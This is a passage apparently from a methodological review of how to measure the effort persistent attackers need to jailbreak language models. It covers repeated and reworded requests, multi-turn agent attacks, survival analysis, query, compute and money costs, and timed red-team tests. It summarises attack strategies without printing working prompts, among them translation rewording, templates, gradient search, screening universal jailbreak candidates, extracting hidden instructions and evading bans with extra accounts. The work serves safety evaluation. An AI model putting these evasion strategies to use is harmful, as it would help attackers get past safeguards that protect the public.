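The tester estimates α from how unevenly the successes fall across the requests. Suppose 70% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Since (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.5, going to 1,000 attempts would halve the share of requests that have not succeeded, from 30% to 15%, and another tenfold increase would halve it again.

Feng and colleagues tried this on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Estimating p separately for each request gave an average error of 12.04 points, and its predictions were too low in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The new method's largest error was about six points, when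 it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. In one case, ten attempts per request were enough to predict the rate at 50 attempts to within half a point.

The true rates at 1,000 attempts were all above 70%, so these results don't establish that the method works on a system that resists most requests. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), for example, a single Beta distribution fitted the requests badly. Some succeeded on nearly every try, while a large share never succeeded in 100 tries. The paper therefore added a separate group of requests with p fixed at zero.

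That addition changes the long-run forecast. With a Beta distribution alone, every request succeeds eventually, but with a group of requests whose success rate is fixed at zero, the curve levels off below 100%. We can't tell which is right from a hundred failures per request, because a rare success could easily take longer to appear. The difference hardly matters for an asker who will stop after 100 attempts, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to claim that some content is out of reach.

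The number of requests in the test also limits how far the results can be extrapolated, according to *Escaping Alignment* (2026). Suppose the hardest of 50 requests succeeds once in 2,000 attempts. Well beyond 2,000 attempts, nearly all the others will have succeeded, and the rest of the curve mostly describes that one request. At that point, adding requests helps much more than adding attempts.

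### Repeating, rewording and continuing the conversation

A user can persist by repeating a request word for word, rewording it or continuing the conversation. Each method needs its own test because each can reveal a different weakness.

Sending the same request repeatedly, each time in a fresh conversation, shows how much restricted content gets through by chance. Doing this takes patience but no skill, so the result is a reasonable estimate of what a persistent novice could obtain. The method will find very little on a system that gives canned refusals.

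Rewording shows whether a refusal depended on how the asker phrased the request. *Escaping Alignment* counts the wordings and the answers to each wording separately. This is worth copying because the result depends on how a fixed number of requests is split between new wordings and repeats. Suppose half of all wordings succeed 20% of the time and the rest never work. An asker who picks one wording at random and sends it ten times has about a 45% chance of at least one success. Sending ten different wordings once each raises that chance to 65%.

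A fair test of rewording gives the unaltered request as many tries as the reworded versions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this, and their own results illustrate why. On Llama 2, an automated rewriting method succeeded on none of the 50 requests, while 100 unaltered tries per request produced successes for half of them, according to the same judge. But the rewriting test judged only five final versions per request, so repetition had twenty times as many chances. On Vicuna, another old model, rewriting scored 64%, compared with 24% for a single unaltered try, and some of that gain may have come from the extra tries.

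Rewording can also change which task the model performs. When the same team translated the requests into four less widely spoken languages, 31 of the 50 answers selected from Vicuna only translated the request back into English. Across three models, the judge that checked for refusal phrases scored the translated requests at 96.0%, while the stricter judge scored them at 2.7%.

In a continuing conversation, the asker can respond to what the model said, so the attempts are no longer independent and the formula for k attempts doesn't apply. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested such conversations with agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. An automated tester pursued each harmful task in steps, over as many as ten messages, and tried up to ten different plans. The score, out of 100, reflects how much of the task the agent completed under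 the best plan.

| Model | One message | Up to 5 plans | Up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

The scores roughly doubled for three of the five models. The single message seems to have had only one try, while the conversations had up to 100 messages and counted the best result, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from conversing and how much from trying more often. Longer conversations don't always help, since a method built for chatbots, also with up to five plans, scored below the single message on all five models. Cisco's researchers tested well-known commercial models and, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, also concluded that single-message tests understate what persistent people can obtain.

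Talokar and colleagues also ran their plans in seven languages, which is another test of rewording. Against GPT-5.1, between 44% and 53% of tasks succeeded in each language, and 77% succeeded in at least one. If success in one language were independent of success in another, about 99% would have succeeded in at least one. The actual figure is lower because many of the same tasks failed in every language, much like the 80 requests that system D never answers.

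### Time to the first success

Talokar's team and a second paper from 2026 both use survival analysis to study persistence. Medical researchers use these methods to study how long patients live after treatment. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, so the researchers know only that they lived at least that long. Testers have the same problem with requests that are still unanswered when the budget runs out. Statisticians call such cases "censored", a term unrelated to political censorship.

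If T, the effort needed to get a usable answer, is counted in attempts, the survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the share of requests still without a usable answer after t attempts. The discovery curve, 1 − S(t), is the same as the access curve.

If every request gets the full budget, the tester can draw this curve just by counting. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate is useful when some runs end early, for example because the system bans an account. It estimates S(t) as the product of (1 − d_k/n_k) over all attempts k up to t, where d_k is the number of first successes at attempt k and n_k is the number of requests still running at that attempt.

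Suppose a test starts with ten requests. Two succeed on the first attempt, and bans then end two other runs. Of the remaining six, three succeed on the second attempt. The estimate of S(2) is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the discovery curve stands at 60%. Counting the two banned runs as failures would give 50%. The 60% estimate is sound only if the banned runs would have gone like the others, which is doubtful if bans follow the most suspicious requests. It also estimates success in the absence of bans, so the 50% figure is more relevant to someone who can't get another account and would have to stop when banned.

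The hazard is the chance of success on attempt t among the requests that have failed so far. It can fall even if the model isn't becoming more resistant, because the easier requests tend to succeed first, leaving the harder ones. In system D, the hazard falls from 10% on the first attempt to about 5.6% on the second and 2.9% on the third, although no request becomes harder.

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent 60 harmful requests to three small open models, repeating each one word for word until it succeeded or had failed ten times. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini had fulfilled 43% of the requests by the fifth attempt and 52% by the tenth. Meta's Llama 3.2 had fulfilled 8% and 10%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 had fulfilled 3% and 7%. In a log-rank test, which compares whole survival curves, Phi-3 differed significantly from the other two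 (p < 0.0001), but Llama and Qwen did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.48).

Phi-3's hazard fell over time, and Topol suggests that its high early values mark a window in which the safeguards weaken. A simpler explanation is that some requests are more likely to succeed than others. The test begins with a fresh conversation, and if every attempt does too, the model has no memory of earlier attempts that could weaken its safeguards. If every request had the same probability of success on each attempt, and 52% succeeded within ten attempts, about 30% would have succeeded by the fifth, compared with the 43% observed.

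The paper's median times to success can also mislead. It reports a median of two attempts for Phi-3, but 57% of requests were still unanswered after five. The median over all requests must therefore be between six and ten, so the reported figure can only describe the requests that succeeded. The judge also adds uncertainty, since it disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of cases in a separate check. Wrongly passing an answer distorts the results more in this design because it ends the run.

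A better summary than the median of the successes is restricted mean jailbreak discovery, which Talokar and colleagues introduced. It is the area under the discovery curve up to a fixed budget B:

RMJD(B) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(B),

where Dis(s) is the share of requests that have succeeded by attempt s. With a budget of ten, a request that succeeds on the first attempt adds ten to the total before averaging, one that succeeds on the tenth adds one, and one that never succeeds adds nothing. Failures therefore pull the average down instead of disappearing from it.

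The choice of budget B can change which system scores higher, as systems A and B from the first section show. Over ten attempts, system A, which climbs steadily from 10% to 100%, has an RMJD of 5.5, while system B, which stays at 30%, has 3.0. Over five attempts, both score 1.5, and over three, system B scores higher (0.9 against 0.6). Anyone who reports RMJD therefore has to state the budget, and should preferably include the curve.

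In Talokar's study, each "attempt" is a whole plan of up to ten messages, so an RMJD from it isn't comparable with one based on single messages. The study used 44 harmful tasks in four versions each, 176 in all. Restricted content was easiest to get from Qwen3-Next, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and hardest to get from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new measure ranked the models in a similar order to the task scores, and the order held at different numbers of plans. The confidence intervals around the curves are probably too narrow, since they appear to treat the four versions of each task as independent.

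The same framework can estimate how much a single factor, such as language, speeds up or slows success. Talokar and colleagues compared each language's hazard with that of English on the same task. A ratio above one means earlier success than in English. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 1.18 to 2.08 for Gemini 3 Flash in Urdu and 0.44 to 0.74 for Qwen3-Next in Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Qwen3-Next's lower ratio seems to come largely from clumsy tool use in Telugu rather than firmer refusals.

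### Whether successes come early

Most of the successes in these tests came early. In Topol's test, the first five of ten attempts produced 26 of the 31 successes against Phi-3, five of the six against Llama and two of the four against Qwen. In Talokar's test, the first five of ten plans reached between 87% and 94% of the final score, depending on the model.

Newer and better-defended models show a similar pattern. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested 7,826 harmful requests on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using an automated method with up to three rounds of rewriting. The first round produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 (52%) and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1 (54%), compared with the third that an even spread across rounds would give. These shares are approximate because the totals differ from the 393 and 685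 successes that a panel of judge models confirmed. Each round also includes several rewordings, so a first-round success may have taken more than one attempt.

What counts as an early success depends on where the test stops, because a test limited to three rounds can't record a success in the fourth. Allowing more attempts does produce late successes. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, one method had succeeded on 83% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini after 200 attempts and on 93% after 1,000, so about one success in ten came after the 200th attempt.

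Early success is expected when requests vary in difficulty, so a tester can capture most of what a casual asker could get by making five or ten attempts on each of many different requests. Claims about determined askers require much longer runs on the hard requests. The pattern doesn't hold for someone searching for a universal jailbreak rather than attacking requests one at a time.

### The least conversation needed

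Counting attempts gives a one-line question the same weight as a carefully constructed page of text. In *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024; published in *EPJ Data Science* in 2025), Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo propose measuring what the asker had to write.

Conversational length is the total length of the asker's messages, in characters, words or bits. Conversational complexity is the amount of information in those messages, defined as their Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that would produce them. The minimum of each measure, over all conversations that obtain a given output, shows how little text or information the asker must supply. If both minimums are low, a short, ordinary exchange is enough to obtain the output.

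No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Burden and colleagues estimate it with a separate language model, Llama 2 7B. The model assigns a probability to each of the asker's messages given the conversation so far, and the estimate is the sum of −log₂(probability) over those messages. A message with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits, and a less probable one adds more.

Three invented conversations that all end in the same harmful output show how the measures differ.

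| Asker's side of the conversation | Length (bits) | Estimated complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One long, elaborate message | 2,224 | 352 |
| One short string of code-like characters | 128 | 134 |
| Two plain messages | 504 | 115 |

The code-like string is the shortest, but few people would think to type it. The two plain messages are the simplest, and Burden and colleagues consider that kind of conversation the most worrying.

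The two measures differed much less in real conversations. The team applied them to about 40,000 conversations in which people had tried to get harmful output from early Anthropic models. Length and complexity had a correlation of 0.949, so in this collection complexity added little information beyond length. Harmful conversations tended to be somewhat longer and more complex than harmless ones, but the two groups overlapped a lot. Together, the measures predicted which conversations were harmful fairly well for a model without safety training, with a score of 0.82 where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For a model trained on human feedback, the score was only 0.62.

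The minimum is closer to what a measure of effective access should capture, but it is hard to estimate. The simplest successful conversation in a collection gives only an upper limit on the minimum, because a simpler one might also have worked. This limit also tends to fall as the collection grows. The comparison between models drew on 6,211 clearly harmful conversations for one model and 22 for another, so the first collection had far more chances to include a very simple one.

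Neither measure records how long someone spent searching for the words that worked. A jailbreak that took a specialist a week to find may be only one paragraph long, so its length would greatly understate the specialist's effort. Its complexity may be high because the wording is so odd, but that would overstate the effort of the next person, who can copy it from a website.

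## Counting the cost in queries, computation and money

Attempts can differ in the resources they use as well as in length. One may be a single short message, while another uses a second model to draft the message and a third to check the reply. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys of jailbreaks and found that 20 of them judged attacks by success rate alone. Cost measures also count the queries, computation or money the attacker used.

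### Cost per success

The simplest cost measure divides the average spending per request by the share of requests that succeed:

cost per success = average budget spent per request / attack success rate.

The average effort per success includes effort on requests that fail. If an attacker uses an average of 20 queries per request and 80% of requests succeed, each success takes 25 queries. If another system takes only 8 queries per request but only 20% of requests succeed, each success takes 40.

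In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) divide the number of queries per success by the number for the same model without a defence. If the undefended model takes 2 queries per success, the two systems above have ratios of 12.5 and 20. TRACE is a defence that trains a model to assess where a conversation is heading before replying. The team applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on 120 harmful requests, using seven automated attack methods that work through conversation. Each row below shows one method.

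| Unit of effort | Success rate, undefended | Success rate, TRACE | Cost ratio | Change in effort per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 90.8% | 20.8% | 6.4 | ×1.5 |
| Messages | 74.2% | 14.2% | 5.2 | ×1.0 |
| Separate attempts | 45.0% | 4.2% | 11.9 | ×1.1 |
| Separate attempts | 80.8% | 20.0% | 6.5 | ×1.6 |
| Search steps | 98.3% | 21.7% | 11.5 | ×2.5 |
| Search steps | 48.3% | 19.2% | 3.1 | ×1.2 |
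| Reformulations | 86.7% | 1.7% | 121.9 | ×2.3 |

The cost ratio in the last column is the change in effort multiplied by the factor by which the success rate fell. In the second row, the attacker spent about the same effort on both models, so the ratio of 5.2 reflects only the fall in success rate from 74.2% to 14.2%. Effort never rose by more than a factor of about two and a half, partly because every method has a cap. For example, a method that allows three attempts can't use more than three times as many on a stronger defence. Most of the cost ratio therefore comes from the success rate, which it was meant to supplement.

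The ratio of 121.9 is also based on only 2 successes in 120 requests, a rate of 1.7%. A third success would have cut the ratio to about 81. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.2% to 5.9%, which corresponds to ratios from about 1,000 down to 35 if effort stays the same. With no successes, the formula divides by zero, so a tester can report only a minimum. For example, zero successes in 120 independent requests are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5%, so the effort per success is at least 40 times the average budget.

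The methods are measured in different units, so these ratios can't be used to tell which one took the fewest resources. Even the two methods measured in messages may need messages of very different lengths. The tests of those two methods also ran three conversations for every request, even when the first one succeeded. A real attacker would stop after a success, so the tests overstate how many messages a success takes. The overstatement is probably larger for the undefended model, where early successes are more common, which would make the ratios for those two methods too low.

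### Averages over requests that never succeed

The average number of attempts per success can depend heavily on the cap, meaning how many times the attacker tries a request before giving up. System C from the previous section fulfils every request with probability 0.1 on each attempt, so a success takes 10 attempts on average whatever the cap. System D fulfils 20 of its 100 requests with probability 0.5 on each attempt and never fulfils the other 80. With a cap of one, a success on System D also takes 10 attempts. With a cap of ten, the attacker makes about 40 attempts on the 20 easier requests and 800 on the rest, or about 42 per success. With a cap of twenty, the figure is about 82. The figure rises because the attacker spends more attempts on the 80 requests that never succeed, not because System D has become harder to use.

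The average number of attempts has the same problem. Miah and colleagues also tried an automated single-message method on their defended models, with up to ten attempts per request. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they report an average of 9.2 "attempts to jailbreak". Only 16.7% of the requests succeeded, and a third of those had succeeded by the third attempt, so the average must count each failure as ten attempts. If so, the successful requests took about five attempts on average. The reported average would have been 84 if the cap had been 100 and no more requests had succeeded.

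If some requests never succeed, the true average effort is infinite, and any finite average depends on where the tester capped the effort. The median is safer if the tester computes it over all requests, including those that failed, and reports "not reached" when fewer than half succeed. The survival methods in the previous section also avoid this problem.

Cost per success is a suitable measure for an asker who would accept any of the answers, such as a spammer who needs one working message out of many, because that asker can drop the difficult requests. For someone who needs one particular answer, and so can't drop a difficult request, the average is of little help in estimating the queries, computation or money required.

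### Discounting successes that took longer

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, give each success a lower score the more steps it took. Their reason is that every extra query gives the company another chance to notice the attack. A failure scores zero, and a success scores

1 − c × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of queries after the first, N is the most the method allows, and c sets the size of the penalty. The cost-aware attack success rate is the average score over all requests. Menon and Cheng set c at 0.2, so a success on the first query scores 1 and a success that uses the whole allowance scores 0.8.

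They tested three methods on 100 harmful requests and three old open models. On one of the models, Zephyr, a method that rewrites a request over 20 rounds succeeded 60% of the time, and one that sends a single reworded request succeeded 60.8% of the time. The discount lowered the first figure to 48% and left the second unchanged. This correction is sensible because the two methods succeeded about equally often and the first needed far more queries, but reporting each success rate with its number of rounds would have shown this without a formula.

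The paper gives no argument for squaring the number of steps, which penalizes early steps very little. With 20 extra queries allowed, a success that uses ten of them loses 5% of its score. If each query instead carried the same independent risk of detection, and an attacker had an 80% chance of staying undetected through all 20, the chance of detection by the tenth would be about 11%, more than twice the 5% penalty. If the penalty stands for money, a constant charge per query would make more sense.

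The square could be right if the risk rises with each query, for example because a company grows more suspicious of an account that keeps sending borderline requests. The discount would then need to match how quickly real systems catch people, which Menon and Cheng didn't measure. The choice of c is also arbitrary. At 0.2, no success can lose more than a fifth of its score, so a method that succeeds on 60% of requests after hundreds of queries will always outrank a one-query method that succeeds on 47%.

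Dividing by each method's own limit causes a bigger problem, because researchers could improve their method's score by raising its limit, even if the method never used the added queries. A success after 20 extra queries loses 20% of its score if the limit is 20, but only about 0.1% if the limit is 250.

The results for the rewriting method suggest that the score didn't measure its effort. Its success rates on the three models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and its discounted scores were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each score is exactly 0.8 times the success rate, so every success received the maximum penalty. The paper confirms that this method used all 20 rounds in the experiments. A request that could have succeeded in the second round therefore got the same score as one that needed the twentieth. The fixed number of rounds is enough to explain the result, though Menon and Cheng suggest that each round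 of this method takes more effort than a step of the others.

### Computation

Queries to the target leave out work that the attacker does elsewhere, such as running a second model to write the messages. Ehghaghi and colleagues count that work too. Their measure, computational pressure, is the total number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) spent on a request, averaged over all requests. Processing L tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with a model of P parameters takes about

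2 × P × L operations.

A 7-billion-parameter model uses about 3.5 trillion operations to produce a 250-token answer. Some methods also calculate how to adjust the input, and each such calculation adds about twice that many operations. The team adds up the operations at every step and reports the compute needed for half the requests to succeed.

The researchers tested ten models with three kinds of method. The template method disguises the request with ready-made wording, the rewriting method uses a second model to revise it, and the gradient method uses the target's internal calculations to search for text that weakens its refusal. The gradient method needs a copy of the model, and it uses far more computation because it tries more than a hundred candidates per step. For Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of training, the compute needed on 200 harmful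 requests was as follows, in trillions of operations:

| Stage of training | Gradient | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Trained on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Trained on preferences between answers | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Trained with rewards for checkable answers | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

The finished model was easier to break than the version two stages earlier. With templates, the success rate after ten steps was 90% for the finished model, up from 50% for the earlier version, and the compute needed to succeed on half the requests fell by half. A developer who tested only the earlier version would have overestimated how well the released model was protected.

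Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, going from half a billion parameters to 7 billion raised the compute needed by the gradient method twentyfold, from 20.0 to 399.7. Most of that increase comes from the larger model needing about 15 times as much compute for each calculation, because it has about 15 times as many parameters, rather than from the attack taking longer to succeed. For templates, the increase was only from 8.2 to 22.8, and Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives little protection against low-compute methods.

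That conclusion is probably right, because templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model within ten steps. But the compute figures are weak evidence for it, because they include the tester's judge, an 8-billion-parameter model run on every answer. Someone who reads the answers personally wouldn't need the judge. On the smallest target, it accounts for over 95% of the template method's compute. The judge's compute doesn't grow with the target's size, so including it hides much of the increase in compute needed to run larger targets.

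The absolute totals also look doubtful. The paper gives the judge's input as roughly 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. Reading that once would take about 30 trillion operations, but several of the reported totals are lower. The paper's other summary, "average efficiency", also looks doubtful because its formula gives an average success rate, while the results are in success per trillion operations.

An attack can require a lot of computation but few queries to the target. In another experiment, the team ran the gradient method on a small open model and sent the resulting text to Qwen3-8B, as an attacker might do with a model that only its developer can run. The attack succeeded on 15% of requests within ten steps, and then its success rate levelled off. The target's developer would have seen only a few queries, because the search ran on the attacker's own machine. That search should count towards a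 measure of the attacker's total resources, but not towards a measure of detection risk.

### Information in each reply

The other measures record what particular methods spent. The minimum from *Bits Leaked per Query*, which came up earlier in connection with small leaks, is meant to hold for every method. Masahiro Kaneko and Timothy Baldwin of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, treat each reply as a noisy clue about something the attacker wants to know, such as the hidden instructions a company has given its chatbot. The information in a reply, I, is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. Since N replies can reveal at most N × I bits, the paper argues that reducing the chance of error to ε takes at least

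log₂(1/ε) / I queries.

For a 1% chance of error, that is 67 queries at 0.1 bit per reply and 7 at 1 bit.

Those figures are valid only if the answer has many possible values. For K equally likely values, the paper derives a minimum of

((1 − ε) × log₂K − 1) / I.

For an attacker searching 1,000 possible passwords, this gives 89 queries at 0.1 bit per query and 9 at 1 bit per query. The simpler formula gives a safe minimum when there are about 210 or more possibilities.

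The paper also applies the simpler formula to yes-or-no questions, where it overestimates the number of queries needed. A single reply that carries a full bit settles such a question, so the attacker needs one query, not the seven the formula gives. The formula also overestimates when replies are noisy. Suppose yes and no are equally likely and each reply points to the right answer 68.4% of the time, which works out at 0.1 bit per reply. An attacker who keeps asking until one answer leads by six will be wrong less than 1% of the time and will need about 16 queries on average, compared with 67 under the formula. This matters because the paper treats the success of a jailbreak as a yes-or-no question.

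Learning whether a request will succeed is also different from getting the content. An attacker who becomes certain that a model will always refuse has gained information but no usable content. The bound is more relevant to extracting a hidden text, because there the attacker wants the information itself.

The experiments support the narrower claim that attackers need fewer queries when replies reveal more. Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, on three tasks: extracting hidden instructions, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. They allowed up to 2,000 queries. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities the model assigned to each word, and a few dozen when shown the model's written reasoning.

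For methods that adapted to the replies, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the information I, so doubling I halved the number of queries. Methods that only paraphrased the request, without using the replies, didn't follow this pattern. A company that displays its model's reasoning may therefore greatly reduce the number of queries an adaptive attack needs, without changing how often the model refuses a single request.

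The team couldn't observe I directly, so they trained another model to estimate it. Their estimates are designed not to exceed the true value, but underestimating the leak overstates the minimum number of queries, so a company relying on the bound could think its model is safer than it is. For jailbreaks, they also counted any answer that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged as harmful, whether or not it was useful.

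MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025) suggests using the bound to set query limits. A service that leaks 0.1 bit per reply and allows 20 queries an hour leaks at most 2 bits an hour. An attacker trying to identify one of 1,000 passwords would need at least four and a half hours. Ten accounts could cut that to less than half an hour, so the limit's effectiveness also depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

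### From tokens to money

Developers that sell access through a programming interface usually charge by the token. For each attack, Xu and colleagues add up the input and output tokens of every model involved, including any that help the attacker. They separately add up the time each round takes. The token total can't be converted directly into money, because output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. It is better to record input and output tokens separately and apply the prices on the day of the test.

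*The Trojan Example* (2025) estimates the cost of an automated method against GPT-4o, at prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Preparing the attack costs $0.00014. Each round then costs $0.00010 for the model that rewrites the request and $0.00358 for the target, so five rounds cost about 1.85 cents. The paper calls this less than 2 cents per jailbreak, but it is the cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If 70% of attempts succeeded, each success would cost 2.6 cents. The estimate also leaves out the cost of judging the answers.

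*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) includes the judge in its costs and reports $0.30 to $1.20 for each run of up to four turns. That is 16 to 65 times the other estimate, although conversations, repeated attempts and different models also account for some of the difference. Runs that succeeded early typically cost $0.30 to $0.50, while those that used all 20 iterations cost $0.80 to $1.20. Averaging only the successful runs would therefore leave out many of the most expensive ones. If half the runs succeeded at $0.40 each and the other half failed at $1 each, each success would cost $1.40 once the failures were included.

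Finding a universal jailbreak takes more resources, because the attacker has to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues estimate the resources needed by two kinds of attacker. One runs a full statistical test on every candidate. The other first tries each candidate on a few requests (eight per domain in the researchers' own testing) and fully tests only those that look promising.

Screening candidates before testing them fully can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose one candidate in 20 is reliable and a full test takes 100 queries. An attacker who fully tests every candidate would need an average of 2,000 queries to find a reliable one. An attacker who screens 20 candidates with eight queries each and fully tests two of them would need 360. An estimate based on the first attacker would make the system look more than five times as secure.

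Timm and colleagues also consider how much successful jailbreaks differ from one another. A single patch may block ten variations on one idea, but probably not ten unrelated methods. Two systems can therefore start with the same number of working jailbreaks, found with the same resources, but a month later one may take far more resources to jailbreak than the other.

### The cheapest route

An attacker who can choose between methods will normally use the one that works with the least computation. For the finished version of Tulu 3, the gradient method needed 503.6 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests, templates needed 25.7 trillion, and the third method needed 72.4 trillion. The average is about 201 trillion, nearly eight times what an attacker using templates would need. Doubling the computation for the gradient method would raise the average to 368 trillion, but an attacker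 using templates would still need 25.7 trillion.

In Ehghaghi and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3-4B with its safety-trained version, the methods other than the cheapest gave conflicting results. The extra training raised the cost of the rewriting method from 31.3 to 44.8, but it also allowed the gradient method to succeed on half the requests, at a cost of 189, which that method had never done on the original model. The cost of the cheapest method, templates, rose only from 21.2 to 24.5, an increase of about 16% for someone who knows about the templates and wants any half of the answers.

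Ranking defences by their average cost ratio can also put them in the wrong order. In tests by Miah and colleagues, a filter that monitors the course of a conversation had an average ratio of 6.4 over seven methods, while STAIR, which trains the model to reason about safety, averaged 4.3. But the filter's average came mostly from one method, with a ratio of 31.3. The ratio was 1.5 or less for four of the other six, so an attacker could have avoided most of the extra cost by choosing one of those four. The seven methods also succeeded more often against the filter, at 50.6% on average compared with 31.4% against STAIR.

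The lowest cost found in a test is an upper limit on the true minimum, because a method the tester didn't try, such as an unpublished one, could cost less. That figure may still underestimate the cost for a novice who has never heard of the method used. A useful report would specify who is asking, list the methods that person could plausibly know, and give the lowest cost among them.

The method that needs the fewest queries per success may obtain very little content. Suppose method A uses 1 query and works on 30% of requests, while method B uses 20 and works on 80%. A then needs 3.3 queries per success and B needs 25. Someone who wants any answer will use A, but someone who wants most of the answers will also need B. Trying A first, and B only if A fails, takes an average of 15 queries per request. If the two methods succeed independently, this obtains 86% of the answers at 17.4 queries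 each. Choosing the successful method with fewer queries for each request after seeing the results would give a lower figure, but an asker doesn't know in advance which method will work.

The computing cost is often tiny. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed half an hour to an hour on one graphics processor to run either the template or the rewriting method on 200 requests, with up to ten steps each, which is 9 to 18 seconds per request. The gradient method took about one to three minutes per request. If the processor cost $1 an hour to rent, even the slowest method would cost about 5 cents per request.

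A large search can be affordable too. Screening 1,000 candidate jailbreaks on eight requests in each of five domains would take 40,000 queries, which would cost about $143 at the price per target query in *The Trojan Example*. A newer model with higher prices and longer replies might cost ten times as much, which many individuals could still afford.

The attacker's time can cost far more than the queries. Suppose someone spends two working days getting a method to run and values that time at $50 an hour. The work costs $800, while using the method on 100 requests at 1.85 cents each costs $1.85. Doubling the price of queries would add $1.85 to the total, but a patch that forced the person to start again would add $800.

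## Measuring how long people take to get through

The two working days in that example were a guess. To measure the figure, a tester has to hire people, give them restricted requests and time them.

### Running a timed test

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could measure how long people take to get restricted content from a model. Their developer is hypothetical, so they report no measured hours, but their design covers most of the decisions a tester has to make.

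The testers are the hired specialists described earlier and members of the public who take part through a bounty. The developer drops specialists who do much worse than the others. This makes sense if the aim is an upper bound on what people can get, but it would distort an estimate for ordinary users. If four testers in ten had no success in 40 hours, that would be useful to know, but the results of the other six wouldn't show it. The bounty introduces a different bias because it pays only for fulfilled requests. Participants will probably give up early on a hard system, so many of the hours they log will come from searches too short to find anything.

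Testers can word a request however they like, split it into parts and combine passages from any number of answers. They submit the combined passages, and a grader scores them against the reference model's answer. Once the score is high enough, the tester moves on to another request. Because the grader scores the combined passages rather than single replies, the test can detect when someone pieces together an answer from harmless-looking parts.

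Telling testers their scores gives them help that a real user lacks. Someone following a chatbot's instructions may discover a mistake only after wasting days on it. Clymer and colleagues consider simulating this lost time with a heavy penalty for each wrong submission. Their main design instead has no penalty but limits how often testers can submit. They mention that Anthropic did the same in a bounty, allowing one submission every five minutes. That limit still allows 96 submissions in an eight-hour day.

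A more generous option is to show testers the correct answer in advance, so they can see at once where the model has gone wrong. In a test that runs for months, testers will learn the answers anyway. The developer then has to stop them from pasting the answer into a request and getting the model to repeat it.

The order of the requests also affects the times. The main design lets testers start with the easiest requests, which a wrongdoer with a real project often can't do. The developer could instead set a realistic order and start different testers at different points, so that the test still covers the whole list. Or it could sort the requests into categories and score each tester by the category with the fewest successes. A tester who succeeded on nine planning requests and one technical request would then score one instead of ten.

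The measurement should include only the time that the safeguards add. People spend time typing requests, reading answers and asking follow-up questions even with an unrestricted model, and Clymer and colleagues keep that time separate in their calculations. One way to measure this baseline is to give similar testers the same requests on the reference model. If a request takes 50 minutes on the restricted system and 20 minutes on the reference model, the safeguards added 30 minutes.

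### The safeguard evasion cost curve

Clymer and colleagues draw a safeguard evasion cost curve for each tester. It is an access curve for one person, with effort measured in time and the number of requests fulfilled instead of the share. Its inverse, E(r), is the total time that the safeguards add before the tester has fulfilled r requests.

Suppose a tester searches for six hours before finding a universal jailbreak and then fulfils a request every 15 minutes. Without patches, ten requests take 8.5 hours. Now suppose the developer patches the system after every three fulfilled requests, as Clymer and colleagues propose, and the tester has to search for two more hours after each patch. Ten requests then take 14.5 hours.

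Bans add to that time. Suppose the system would have banned the tester twice during the first search and once after the first patch. The separate team that tests the identity checks, which it needs to do only once per set of checks, has found that a new account takes an hour of work and two days of waiting.

| Requests fulfilled | Hours without patches or bans | Hours with patches | Hours with patches and bans | Days spent waiting for accounts |
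|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 8.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 8.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 17.5 | 6 |

The table lists work and waiting separately, whereas Clymer and colleagues add the delay from bans to a single time score. For the same system, the tenth request would take 17.5 hours if that score counted only work and 161.5 hours if it also counted waiting, which makes up nearly nine-tenths of the larger figure.

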